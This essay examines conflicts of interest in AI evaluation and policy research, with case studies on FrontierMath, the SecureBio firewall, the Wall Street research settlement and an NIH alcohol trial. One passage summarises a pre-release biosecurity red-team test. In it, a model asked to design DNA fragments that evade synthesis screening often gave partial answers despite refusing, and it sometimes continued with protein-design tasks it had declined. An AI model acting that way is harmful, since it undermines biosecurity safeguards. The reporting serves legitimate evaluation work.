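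The problems that Epoch withheld provide better evidence, because a model that had benefited from access should do worse on them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the results for a 2026 OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. On the main set, OpenAI could see all 290 problems and the solutions to 237. The model solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the rest. On a harder set called Tier 4, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems. The model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems across two runs, including five that had been withheld from OpenAI.

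These results give no clear sign that access inflated the scores, but they do not rule it out. Only 53 solutions were withheld, and a rough calculation from the main set suggests that the true advantage on problems with known solutions could be as large as 25 percentage points, or that there could be a small disadvantage. The comparison also covers later models, so it cannot settle what happened with o3. Still, withholding solutions let outsiders test for bias, whereas disclosure alone could only alert them to the possibility.

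### What Epoch changed afterwards

By June 2025 Sevilla had accepted that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. He promised that Epoch would tell all contributors about funding in advance and name the funders of any new benchmark when it was released. He also promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them.

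Epoch has applied these promises to a newer benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* pilot announcement names the funder, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, in its first line. Epoch owns the benchmark and sells anyone access, on the same terms, to the programs that check proposed solutions. By the July 2026 launch, only OpenAI had bought access, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. The new terms prevent a repeat of the exclusive access, but Epoch still earns money from a company whose models it tests. OpenAI also paid Epoch in 2026 to audit the original benchmark's data.

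The promise to tell contributors in advance may be the most important change for them. A mathematician who objects to helping OpenAI cannot take back a problem the company already owns, whereas a reader who learns about a sponsor late can still reinterpret a score.

### A statement that names the recommendations

Most conflict statements list ties without explaining what they might have affected. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) explains some of these possible effects. The paper ranks projects that could protect AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse, based on the judgements of more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and elsewhere. Several co-authors work at RAND, an American research organisation, and others work at companies that sell AI security services.

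Three co-authors work for Irregular, which tests and audits AI systems for developers and governments, and two of them are founders who own shares in it. A fourth co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The disclosure statement names both companies and lists recommendations that could enlarge their markets. Readers can look up those recommendations in the paper's rankings.

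| Recommendation | Company that could gain | Experts' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for what AI agents may do | Watertight AI | 3rd for importance |
| Public-private partnerships on AI security | Irregular | 6th for importance |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | Irregular | 7th for importance |
| Formal verification of security properties | Watertight AI | 9th for importance |
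| Risk management framework for AI agents | Watertight AI | 10th for importance, 4th for cost-effectiveness |
| Specifications for top-tier security testing | Irregular | 2nd for cost-effectiveness |

Half of the ten most important priorities could therefore bring business to a co-author's company. This doesn't show that anyone skewed the rankings. People who think auditing is important tend to start auditing companies, and the experts might have ranked it highly anyway. But a sceptical official can use the table to see where she needs a second opinion. She can accept the top-ranked proposal, a national strategy to deter attacks on AI systems, without worrying about either company, and ask someone unconnected to Irregular whether the government should pay for audits. With only a list of employers, she would have to distrust the whole paper equally or ignore the list.

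The statement also discloses that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. This arguably matters more than their shares, because whoever writes the questions can influence the ranking without changing any answers. A reader who knows this can check whether the interviews described auditing more favourably than the alternatives.

Even this statement leaves out the interests of Palo Alto Networks and Prometheus, which employ two other co-authors, and RAND's own ties to AI companies. It also omits the value of the founders' shares and the source of the study's funding.

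RAND also gave the full statement to the paper's peer reviewers, who had no financial interest in the organisations affected. It asked them whether the method could have favoured the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Gekker and colleagues justify this by citing research which found that reviewers scrutinise a paper more closely when they know about its authors' conflicts. In at least one large trial, however, disclosure made almost no difference to how reviewers rated manuscripts' quality. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, randomly gave some reviewers at an emergency medicine journal the authors' disclosures and withheld them from others. Those reviewers received ordinary disclosures without RAND's specific questions, which may be the more useful part of its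 procedure.

### Experiments on advisers and the people they advise

Disclosure could even make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked some participants to estimate the value of the coins in a jar seen only briefly and from a distance. Other participants, the advisers, could examine the jar more closely and then send the estimators a suggested value. Estimators earned more when they were accurate.

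In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate. These advisers suggested about $16.50 on average, and the estimators guessed about $14. In a second group, advisers earned more when the estimators guessed high, and the estimators did not know this. The average suggestion was about $20 and the average guess about $17. In a third group, advisers had the same conflict of interest, but the estimators knew about it. The average suggestion was about $24 and the average guess about $18.

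The estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by about $4, more than the extra discount, so disclosure left the advisers better off and the estimators worse off.

Cain and his co-authors suggested two reasons. Advisers who expect others to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel that, having given a warning, they have done their duty and can fairly exaggerate. Psychologists call this moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, a 2011 paper by the same three researchers, reported similar effects in further experiments.

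Later studies show that the result depends on the setting. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who had to disclose were more likely to turn the conflict down, and their advice became less biased. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure could also reduce bias when advisers' role had a strong norm of putting clients first.

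The coin experiment applies only partly to research institutions. Its advisers were strangers who gave a number, faced no reviewers and had no reputation to protect. A testing institute publishes its methods, and other experts may catch an exaggeration. It also writes for many readers and can hardly predict how much each will discount its findings, so it seems unlikely to exaggerate deliberately to offset their suspicion.

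The estimators' difficulty applies more closely to AI safety. They knew that the advice was biased but had no good way of working out by how much, and a minister reading a sponsored report on an unreleased model is in the same position. Disclosure can also lead readers to distrust sound research. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked doctors to assess invented drug trials that varied in funder and rigour. The doctors trusted industry-funded trials less, whether the trials were rigorous or weak. A reader who did the same in AI safety would discount careful company-funded work along with careless work.

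Research institutions usually choose their sponsors, so they are more like the advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest. An institute that knows it must publish a contract may reject terms it would be embarrassed to defend. Epoch changed the terms it offers only after a public dispute, so its case is weak evidence that a disclosure rule alone would have had the same effect.

Moral licensing could also affect an institution. Once it has listed its sponsors publicly, its managers may feel they have dealt with the problem and sign the next company contract more readily. None of these experiments tested that. An institute could watch for it by publishing each year the share of its income that comes from developers, which would require it to disclose amounts as well as names.

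## Firewalls inside a research organisation

An organisation that publishes its sponsor's name still has the sponsor's money. A firewall limits the money's effects by letting the sponsor's payments, information, staff and wishes reach one part of the organisation but not the people in other parts who design tests and write up the results.

Suppose an institute has one division that builds outbreak detectors with a developer's grant and another that tests the developer's models. Disclosure would make the grant known to readers. Recusal would remove one person, such as a tester whose husband works for the developer, from one assessment. A firewall would cover everyone in the testing division for as long as it was in place, and the institute would keep the grant. Full institutional separation would move the testers into another organisation with its own board, accounts and name. That would block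 more of the ways the developer could influence the testing, but the testers would lose the laboratories, lawyers and biologists they now share, which may be why the two divisions are in the same institute.

### Five channels and how to check them

The basic financial rule is that a grant can be spent only by the division it is meant for and must be kept in a separate account. An outsider can check this in audited accounts, and in the grant agreement if the institute publishes it. Overheads, the part of a grant that pays for rent and administration, need a closer look. If the developer's grant covers most of the rent on a building both divisions use, the testers depend on the grant even though they never spend any of it.

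Information can leak in both directions. A tester who hears that the developer will soon decide on a renewal may soften a draft. A colleague on the grant who sees the draft early may ask the testers to reconsider. The institute can forbid such conversations or require a compliance officer to attend them, and it can restrict access to the files. This channel will be the hardest for outsiders to check, because informal conversations leave no record. A monitor with access to meeting logs and file permissions could check part of it. Disclosure also weakens this barrier, since testers will know about any grant their institute announces.

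Testers also care about their pay and their next job, so the head of testing should decide both, using criteria written down in advance. Nobody from the sponsored division should have a say. It is more revealing to track testers' careers over several years than to read an organisation chart, because the careers show whether testers who write gentle reports do better than those who write harsh ones.

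The rule for choosing projects is that the testing division decides which models to test and which tests to run. Outsiders can compare the tests it ran on the sponsor's models with those it ran on other developers' models, and ask about any differences. A public list that records each assessment when it starts would also reveal any that were dropped without announcement.

Publication is the easiest channel of sponsor influence to write rules for. The contract should let the sponsor check a draft for trade secrets, but the testers should decide what the report concludes and when it comes out. A published log of the changes the sponsor requested would let readers see whether the sponsor kept to the contract.

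### SecureBio's grant from the OpenAI Foundation

In August 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has almost the same board. The grant is for SecureBio's detection division, which reads the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs to catch new pathogens, including engineered ones not on any list of known threats. SecureBio plans to use the money over the next year to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three. A second division, the AI team, tests how far AI models, including OpenAI's, could help someone misuse biology.

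According to SecureBio, the divisions have separate leadership, budgets and deliverables. The grant may fund only detection, and it puts no limits on what any part of SecureBio can research, publish or say. The head of the detection division has since added that the money sits in its own account, as the foundation required as a condition of the grant, and that nobody in detection reviews the AI team's assessments before they go out.

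The AI team also has written rules. SecureBio says it chooses its own methods, controls the analysis and the writing, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions. It also keeps some test questions entirely private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest, which guards against the problem Epoch AI had with FrontierMath.

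These rules cover publication more thoroughly than decisions not to publish. SecureBio commits to publishing its own report or statement where public disclosure is "appropriate", and it decides when that is. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether SecureBio withheld an assessment for safety reasons, withheld it to avoid a dispute, or never did one.

### The GPT-5.5 assessment

The best evidence that SecureBio's firewall works comes from April 2026. The AI team had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, with the company's separate biological content filters switched off. The detection division had been discussing the grant for months and still had no answer. The AI team's leaders knew this, and the team published its assessment while the grant was pending.

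Some findings were uncomfortable for OpenAI. SecureBio reported that the newer version outscored every human expert who had taken its virology test. In one task, the model was asked to design viral DNA fragments that would get past the screening used by companies that sell DNA. It refused, wholly or partly, in 23% of attempts, but even then it typically submitted a partly correct answer. In a set of protein-design tasks, it often declined, proposed a safer-sounding alternative and then carried on, sometimes far enough to solve the original problem.

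The summary at the top of the assessment is milder. It describes "relatively robust refusals" and says that the models regularly steered risky questions towards safer answers. It warns that rewording a request could weaken the refusals, and it describes the models' potential to help experts with planning as a critical concern. But it does not mention that a refusal could contain part of the answer. The head of detection later called the safeguards on those benchmarks illusory.

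There are innocent explanations for the difference. The summary's remarks on refusals draw on about 22 hours of conversation between the models and three specialists, and refusals seem to have held up better there than in the automated tasks. The tests also could not show how the released product would behave, because OpenAI's filters were off. Still, a slight softening would help a sponsor most in the summary, because that is the part busy officials read.

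The assessment is strong evidence that nobody suppressed the findings, but very weak evidence that the team had not grown more generous. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unaffected team would publish something this critical nine times in ten, a team whose managers suppressed bad news one time in ten, and a team that had grown more generous eight times in ten. Seeing the assessment would then favour "unaffected" over "suppressed" by nine to one, but over "more generous" by only nine to eight. The assessment also cannot be compared with what the same people would have written with no grant pending, because no such report exists.

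SecureBio's own staff also picked this example. The pressure may well be greater later, since the grant pays for about a year of work and SecureBio says a system able to protect a whole country would need significantly more money. An assessment written shortly before a renewal decision, when the division has staff and contracts to maintain, would be a harder test than one written before the first payment.

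A second assessment helps a little, because it openly criticises the model it tested. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers OpenAI's next flagship, which went to a limited group of organisations in June 2026. It found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. The report closes by thanking OpenAI's team for the opportunity and looking forward to more work with AI companies. This is ordinary courtesy, but it is addressed to the company that grants the access.

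A better check would compare companies. Someone could remove the developers' names from several years of SecureBio's assessments, ask outside biologists to grade how serious the findings were, and see whether the summaries described equally serious findings more mildly when the company had financial ties to SecureBio. There have been so few assessments so far that this might take years to show anything.

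### What SecureBio's staff concede and what critics object to

The head of detection was the first to raise the main objection, asking whether the AI team might go easier on OpenAI so that detection could get more money later. Separate budgets don't remove this motive, because people can care about colleagues and an employer whose finances they don't handle. The head of detection doesn't expect explicit pressure and worries more about drift.

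OpenAI also paid SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 assessment, as is common among evaluators. The firewall between the two divisions does not help here, because the money goes directly to the AI team. SecureBio now promises to disclose in every public report whether it received funding. The text containing that promise cites the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, so it was written after the GPT-5.5 assessment. The summary of the GPT-5.5 assessment mentions neither a payer nor the pending grant.

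The head of detection is far more worried about depending on AI companies for access, because they decide who may test their models and on what terms. SecureBio cannot change that through its own policies.

When SecureBio's staff discussed the grant online, one critic replied that it is bad for evaluators to depend on companies' payments, and that admitting it doesn't make it better. This is a fair criticism, and it applies to disclosure generally. SecureBio's head of detection had promised to speak out, and resign if necessary, if anyone used the grant as leverage. The critic dismissed this promise because a less scrupulous person would fill the post, though a public resignation would at least alert outsiders. But the promise only covers pressure that someone notices, and a gradual drift towards the sponsor's interests is hard for people inside the organisation to notice.

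The same critic asked whether the AI team had volunteered that it felt free to criticise OpenAI, or had only said so when asked. The reply was that the team had repeatedly encouraged the detection division to accept the money, because it did not expect the grant to affect its work. This makes it unlikely that the division imposed the grant on unwilling colleagues. It is weaker evidence about whether the team's judgement will shift, because the team is badly placed to predict that.

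The critic's most practical suggestion was a multi-year grant, so that SecureBio would not have to think about renewal so soon. SecureBio had asked for only one year, and the head of detection accepted that this might have been a mistake. A longer grant would probably do more for the AI team's independence than more written policy, provided the foundation could not cancel it early.

Critics also fear that the grant makes OpenAI look responsible and eases the pressure on it to slow down. The head of detection shares this concern and ranks it above the others. A firewall does not address it, because the benefit to OpenAI comes from the announcement, however fair the assessments are.

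Refusing the money would also have had drawbacks. The head of detection estimated that refusing only OpenAI-linked money would have delayed the work by about six months, and that refusing everything connected to AI companies, including donations from Anthropic employees, would have made it extremely hard to raise funds. These are a recipient's estimates, but a six-month delay is a small sacrifice if the firewall is weak and an unnecessary one if it is strong, so the decision depends largely on how well the separation works.

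### The 2003 settlement with Wall Street

Investment banks have tried much stricter firewalls, and for long enough for economists to measure the results. A bank's research analysts tell investors whether to buy or sell a company's shares. Its investment bankers earn fees from the same companies by arranging share sales and mergers. In the late 1990s analysts helped pitch for that business, and some bankers influenced analysts' pay, so a "sell" rating could lose the bank a client and the analyst a bonus.

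In April 2003 ten firms settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and other authorities. Two more followed in 2004. The SEC charged some of the firms with publishing fraudulent research and others with making exaggerated claims about companies. The firms neither admitted nor denied the charges. Payments came to more than $1.4 billion. The SEC's *Addendum A* set out the rules the firms had to follow and is more detailed than anything an AI evaluator has adopted on its own.

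| Channel | Rule for the banks | SecureBio's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Senior managers set the research budget without bankers' input | Grant restricted to detection, separate budgets |
| Information | Physical separation; a research manager, lawyer or compliance officer stands between analysts and bankers when they discuss deals | Detection staff do not review assessments before publication |
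| Staff and promotion | Bankers may not evaluate analysts or influence their pay | Separate leadership |
| Choice of projects | Bankers have no say in whether analysts cover a particular company | AI team chooses its methods |
| Publication | A committee without bankers reviews changes in ratings | Developers cannot remove unfavourable findings |
| Outside check | An independent monitor reviews compliance | Public log of changes to the policies |

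Two of the rules would be worth copying. First, a bank that stopped covering a company had to publish a final report explaining why, so an analyst could not avoid giving bad news by falling silent. An AI evaluator could likewise announce when it stops testing a developer's models, and say whether the developer withdrew access. Second, each bank paid its own monitor but could not dismiss the monitor without the approval of SEC staff, and the monitor could take no other work from the bank until three years after the job ended. Payment by the inspected firm is less worrying under these limits, because the firm cannot end the job on its own or use the prospect of a better one to influence the monitor.

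### What happened to analysts' optimism

GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit office, covers ten studies of the settlement and related rules. Six examined whether analysts became less optimistic, and five found they did. In one study, the ratio of buy to sell recommendations had reached 35 to 1 before mid-2000 and was down to 3 to 1 by June 2003.

The settlement can't have caused much of that drop, since the regulators announced it only two months before the end of the period. Technology shares had crashed in the meantime, which gave analysts reason enough to become more pessimistic even without a firewall. The first industry-wide rules on analysts' conflicts, which were looser than the settlement in some respects, also came in 2002.

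Comparisons between banks are more informative, because all of them went through the same crash. *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) examined whether analysts favoured companies that had a banking relationship with their employer. This bias fell substantially after the settlement at the banks that regulators had sanctioned, but there was strong evidence of it at other banks both before and after. The stricter firewall may explain the difference, or the sanctioned banks may have feared a second punishment. An AI evaluator that copied the rules without a regulator to enforce them would get only the effect of the firewall.

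The improvement was also uneven. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative. According to GAO's account of the study, analysts at firms that had recently handled a company's share sale largely stopped giving it extra "buy" ratings, but after the reforms they were less likely than other analysts to rate it "hold" or "sell". The firewall may have been better at stopping undeserved praise than at producing the criticism that a safety evaluator exists to provide.

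Two of the studies in the review tested independence by comparing analysts' recommendations with the share values implied by the analysts' own earnings forecasts. One found that before the reforms the recommendations tended to contradict those values, so analysts were in effect recommending shares that looked expensive by their own forecasts. After the reforms, the recommendations were in line with the values. AI researchers could apply the same test by comparing the wording of an assessment's summary with the scores in its body, which requires no access to the model or the contract.

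Studies disagreed on whether recommendations became more profitable to follow or forecasts more accurate. A later study, covered in Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*, found that recommendations had improved for institutional investors but that small investors had not benefited. The independent monitors found that the banks were generally complying, but some people in the industry told GAO that firms could still get round certain restrictions.

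In 2014, analysts at several firms covered by the settlement improperly helped seek business from a company that was planning to sell shares to the public. FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator, punished the firms under its own rules. Robert Cook, who runs FINRA, describes the episode in *Time to Move On* and argues that the settlement had prevented nothing.

The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) records that in December 2025 the regulator agreed to drop the settling firms' remaining obligations because FINRA's rules now dealt with the same conflicts. A court has approved the change. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected, particularly to losing the requirement for a chaperone whenever analysts and bankers talked. Cook replied that FINRA's rules still bar bankers from reviewing drafts or influencing analysts' pay, and that they cover more than 250 other firms.

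Cook has an interest in the answer, since his organisation wrote the replacement rules. Their wider coverage is an advantage, because the bias persisted at banks outside the settlement. But those banks were already subject to an earlier version of the industry rules, which is a reason to doubt that general rules achieve as much as a strict firewall with a monitor.

Bias was also easier to detect at banks than it is at AI evaluators, because bank analysts issued thousands of ratings on a simple scale, which could later be compared with share prices to see which had been too optimistic. SecureBio publishes a few long reports on models that are soon obsolete. A small breach of its firewall probably wouldn't be detectable from the reports alone, so outsiders would have to inspect the contracts, accounts and drafts.

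### Two divisions with one director, one reserve and one name

An institute's detection division might receive £6 million a year from a developer, while its testing division spends £2 million a year from unrelated sources. Both divisions could obey every rule in the table and still share a director, a reserve fund of £1.5 million, and the name on their reports.

The director never reads a draft, but she appoints the heads of both divisions, and when the head of testing retires she may choose someone more diplomatic. She also knows when the grant is up for renewal and can direct next year's growth to detection. Commercial interests can therefore still influence staffing and the choice of projects through her, because the firewall operates below her level. SEC rules let the heads of research and banking report to the same executive only if that executive had no direct responsibility for banking.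 A director who negotiates with the developer herself would fail that test. The institute could give the negotiations to someone else, though its board would probably still judge her partly on total income. The settlement left a similar gap by allowing analysts' pay to reflect the whole firm's results.

The shared reserve means the developer's funding can still influence the testers. Suppose the developer withdraws its grant after a harsh report, and redundancy payments and leases in the detection division cost the institute £1 million. The reserve falls to £500,000, enough to keep the testing division going for three months instead of nine. The testers received none of the grant, but they are worse off for losing it, and they can foresee this before they publish. Splitting the reserve so that the detection division cannot draw on the testers' share would mostly solve the problem.

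The shared name is harder to deal with because it creates conflicting incentives. The detection division's staff have some reason to want honest testing, since they would be embarrassed too if anyone found out that a report had whitewashed the developer's model. That incentive is weak when nobody else can repeat the test. But a harsh report, whether or not it was right, might put off other companies that were thinking of funding detection.

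Separate accounts and reporting lines don't give the testing division a separate reputation, so closing that channel would mean making the division a separate organisation. SEC rules took a similar approach to banks' investment-advice affiliates. An affiliate was exempt from the restrictions if it shared no officers or employees who could influence its research, and if someone independent assessed the safeguards every year. A testing division that left on those terms would have its own director, reserve and name, but it would still need the developer's permission to test the next model before release.

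## Pausing, declining and recusing during a public mandate

A firewall lets an organisation keep a sponsor's money while it studies the sponsor's products. The alternative is to give something up. Suppose a government asks a researcher who has a grant from an AI developer to lead a public report on AI risks. She has five main options.

| Act | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the mandate | Her role in the report | Informal influence, if she advises the authors |
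| Decline or return the money | Payments from that grant | Hope of a later grant or job, any shares, the need for access to models |
| Suspend the funded work | Payments during the mandate | The rest of the grant, hope of renewal, the need for access |
| Recuse herself from some questions | Her say over those questions | The grant, and her say over everything else |
| Hand over leadership | Her final say over the findings | The grant, and her influence as an author or adviser |

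A researcher who declines the mandate keeps her conflict of interest out of the report, but the government then has to find somebody else, who may know less or have a worse conflict. She could instead return the sponsor's money, but a laboratory halfway through a grant can usually give back only the unspent half.

Suspending a grant stops the payments for a few months, but the researcher can still hope they will resume. Suspension can even give the developer more influence over her. If the developer must pay the grant whatever happens, she has little to lose from writing a harsh report. But if she suspends the grant and the developer can choose whether to restart it, a harsh report could cost her the money.

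Replacing a leader or having her recuse herself doesn't remove her financial interest, but it limits her power to act on it. Recusal does this only when the questions can be separated. She could easily sit out a chapter on one developer's product, but it would be much harder to sit out one on which companies a law should cover, because every duty proposed in the other chapters would fall on those companies. Somebody also has to decide who steps aside, and some public bodies, including the UN panel, have no rules for this.

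A cooling-off period can extend any of these measures. For a fixed time after the report, the researcher accepts no money or jobs from the companies the report affects.

### The alcohol trial

In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, suspended and then ended a trial of moderate drinking. Alcohol companies were paying for most of the trial, so NIH could not have continued it unchanged without their money.

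The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial, or MACH15, aimed to recruit 7,800 people and randomly assign each to have one alcoholic drink a day or none. Researchers would then compare how many in each group developed heart disease or diabetes. Older observational studies had suggested that light drinking protects the heart, but more rigorous studies found less benefit or none, according to *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020). A randomised trial was a sensible way to test whether the benefit was real.

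It was also expensive, at about $100 million. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, part of NIH, expected to pay $20 million over ten years. Five alcohol producers (Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard) agreed to provide about two thirds of the total.

Mitchell and colleagues used emails that NIH published to reconstruct how this came about. In 2013 two researchers approached Diageo. Trade associations and other producers joined the discussions, and an industry body, the International Center for Alcohol Policies, collected the producers' scientific comments. Officials at the alcohol institute acknowledged that the study was very unlikely to go ahead without industry money, so they and the researchers had to persuade the companies that it was in their interests.

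The New York Times reported, based on emails and travel vouchers, that the institute paid for scientists to travel to meetings with executives. The scientists' talks strongly suggested that the results would endorse moderate drinking, and an official who has since retired followed up with appeals for money. According to *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report* (Begley and Joseph, 2018), the researchers told executives in 2014 that the trial was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe".

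The companies asked whether the trial would count breast cancer among its outcomes, whether it would exclude women with a family history of the disease, and how the researchers would communicate negative results. One executive asked whether a narrower age range would be worthwhile. Any of these could be an ordinary scientific question, but the people asking were deciding whether to pay for the trial.

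### What the inquiry found

NIH's director, Francis Collins, ordered two reviews after concerns inside the agency and a newspaper investigation in March 2018. According to NIH's own account (NIH, 2018), the working group that examined the trial's science and planning found that the institute's early and frequent contact with the industry called the impartiality of the planning into question. It also found that the institute's staff had dealt so closely with Kenneth Mukamal of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, who became the lead investigator, that they had in effect steered the funding to him. He and a few colleagues had contributed to the call for applications while officials were writing it, and the officials never presented the call at an open meeting.

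The working group also criticised the design. Outside reviewers thought the trial had too few participants and too short a follow-up to assess cancer properly. Its main measure combined several heart outcomes but left out heart failure. The trial could therefore "show benefits while missing harms".

This kind of drift is hard to see in a finished paper. If the trial had gone ahead, the researchers could have followed their protocol perfectly, reported every result and still given drinkers too favourable a picture. The emails don't prove that the companies dictated any of those choices. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that officials, researchers and executives had produced the biased design together. The researchers stand by their scientific decisions. Both they and NIH officials had repeatedly denied discussing the planning with the industry.

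Collins was less forgiving, saying that some of his own staff and Mukamal had crossed "so many lines" that people were shocked (Rabin, *It Was Supposed to Be an Unbiased Study of Drinking*).

*NIH Halts Controversial Industry-Funded Study of Alcohol's Health Benefits* (Mencimer, 2018) reports that NIH stopped enrolling participants on 10 May 2018, and that Collins told senators a week later that the agency would continue its investigation and decide whether the study was still worth pursuing. The pause was reasonable because it kept the damage from growing while the agency found out what had happened, but it could have come sooner. Collins had ordered the reviews in March, so the trial went on recruiting for at least five more weeks.

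Anheuser-Busch InBev then withdrew its contribution on 9 June (Healio, 2018), citing credibility concerns (Cardiovascular Business). Six days later, an advisory council voted unanimously to end the trial, and Collins agreed. He doubted that its results could still be credible enough to influence anyone, Scientific American reported.

### Why the foundation did not protect the trial

The companies gave the money to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a separate non-profit that raises private donations for NIH's research, instead of paying the researchers directly. On paper, this prevented the companies from using their funding to influence the researchers.

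The reviews found no fault with the foundation. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *NIH Ending Funding for Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2018) reproduces NIH's explanation that employees of the alcohol institute broke the rules before the foundation was involved. By the time the foundation received any money, the companies had heard what the trial was likely to show and had commented on how it would work. The foundation could keep donors away from the researchers after that, but it couldn't undo the earlier conversations.

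The donations were also for one particular trial, which the donors had already discussed with the people who would run it. An intermediary can weaken the link between a donor and a result if it chooses among many applicants, but this one passed the money on to that trial.

The arrangement may even have made the trial look more independent than it was. The foundation named the five companies on its website, but the public register of clinical trials listed only the alcohol institute as sponsor. A doctor who looked up the trial there would have taken it for a government study. This suited the companies. Their executives had sought assurances from the start that the institute would have a central role, which would make other scientists more likely to accept the findings.

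NIH's reforms focus on the period before any money arrives. Its staff must now describe their earlier contacts with potential donors when they propose a partnership. Outside scientists should not help write calls for applications, and NIH must make the final decisions on a trial's design. NIH also planned a central record of partnerships that any of its institutes had declined for non-scientific reasons, so that a donor refused by one institute could not approach another without the refusal being known. An AI institute could keep a similar record with little effort, and could also ask anyone who brings in a developer's grant to list the meetings that led to it.

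These rules do not cover political pressure, which can worry an agency even if it refuses every company donation. Partnership to End Addiction's *STAT*, a summary of reporting on alcohol policy, describes health agencies' fear that upsetting the industry could lead to budget cuts, because lawmakers have ties to it.

### What stopping cost

When NIH suspended enrolment, 105 people had joined the trial, just over 1% of the target. The alcohol institute had spent $4 million, and another $11.8 million had come from the donors. NIH closed the trial gradually, with a formal end date of 31 January 2019. Most of the $15.8 million probably bought nothing that a later study could use, and several years of planning were also lost.

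The scientific loss is harder to judge. The question the trial was meant to answer is still open. A later review reached no conclusions with high certainty, and such certainty is unlikely without a randomised trial, according to the National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts*. But MACH15 could not have settled the whole question, because it was too small and too short to assess cancer. The public lost the chance of a better trial, which somebody might have run if officials had opened the competition and looked for other funders in 2013.

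Stopping a trial at 1% of its recruitment also wastes far less work than stopping it halfway. Similarly, if a commission preparing a public report on AI discovers in its first month that its chair's laboratory depends on a developer, it can replace the chair. If it discovers this in the eighth month, it has to either publish a report tainted by the conflict of interest or publish late.

### What AI experts have given up

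There appears to be no public record of a centre, expert or evaluator suspending company-funded AI work while serving a government, legislature or public inquiry. Some may have done so quietly, since a laboratory has little reason to announce that it has postponed a grant. Suspending work that a company already funds is different from a developer pausing the training of a model, or an evaluator working unpaid, as METR did in one investigation.

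Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made private investments in AI while he chaired a US federal commission on the subject. According to Newsio (2022), ethics experts said that he should not have done so. One of them, Shaub of the Project on Government Oversight, said Schmidt could have told the public about the investments, released his full financial disclosure report, or waited to invest in AI until he was no longer chair.

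Only the last of these, postponing new investments, would have removed an interest, and it would have left any AI shares he already owned. It would still have been easy to adopt. Nobody's salary depends on a chair's new investments, so postponing them does far less harm than suspending a laboratory's grant.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, left OpenAI partly to become less biased. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he explains that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. He also found OpenAI's limits on publishing too restrictive, though he thought some limits were reasonable. He was not serving a public mandate when he left, but he later reviewed a draft of California's expert report on AI. Resigning ended his salary and the company's control over what he published, but a former employee may still have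 friends at the company and own shares in it.

Another expert kept his conflict of interest but took a job with less power. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Holden Karnofsky said that his new role at Carnegie, a think tank, would give him no authority over grants. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the president and a co-founder of Anthropic. He thought the policies he favoured would, if anything, lower the value of the shares he was exposed to, but he did not expect this to reassure everyone. His role wasn't a public mandate either, but the move resembles recusal because he gave up control over money and left readers to judge his arguments.

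### California's expert report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is a good place to look for such declarations, because the state's governor commissioned it from universities at the centre of the field. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, to lead it. They produced the report with some 20 colleagues in June 2025.

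The contributors declared their affiliations. They also said that they had worked in their "own, independent capacity" and that the report did not represent their institutions' positions. The co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models had said much the same six months earlier in their *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024).

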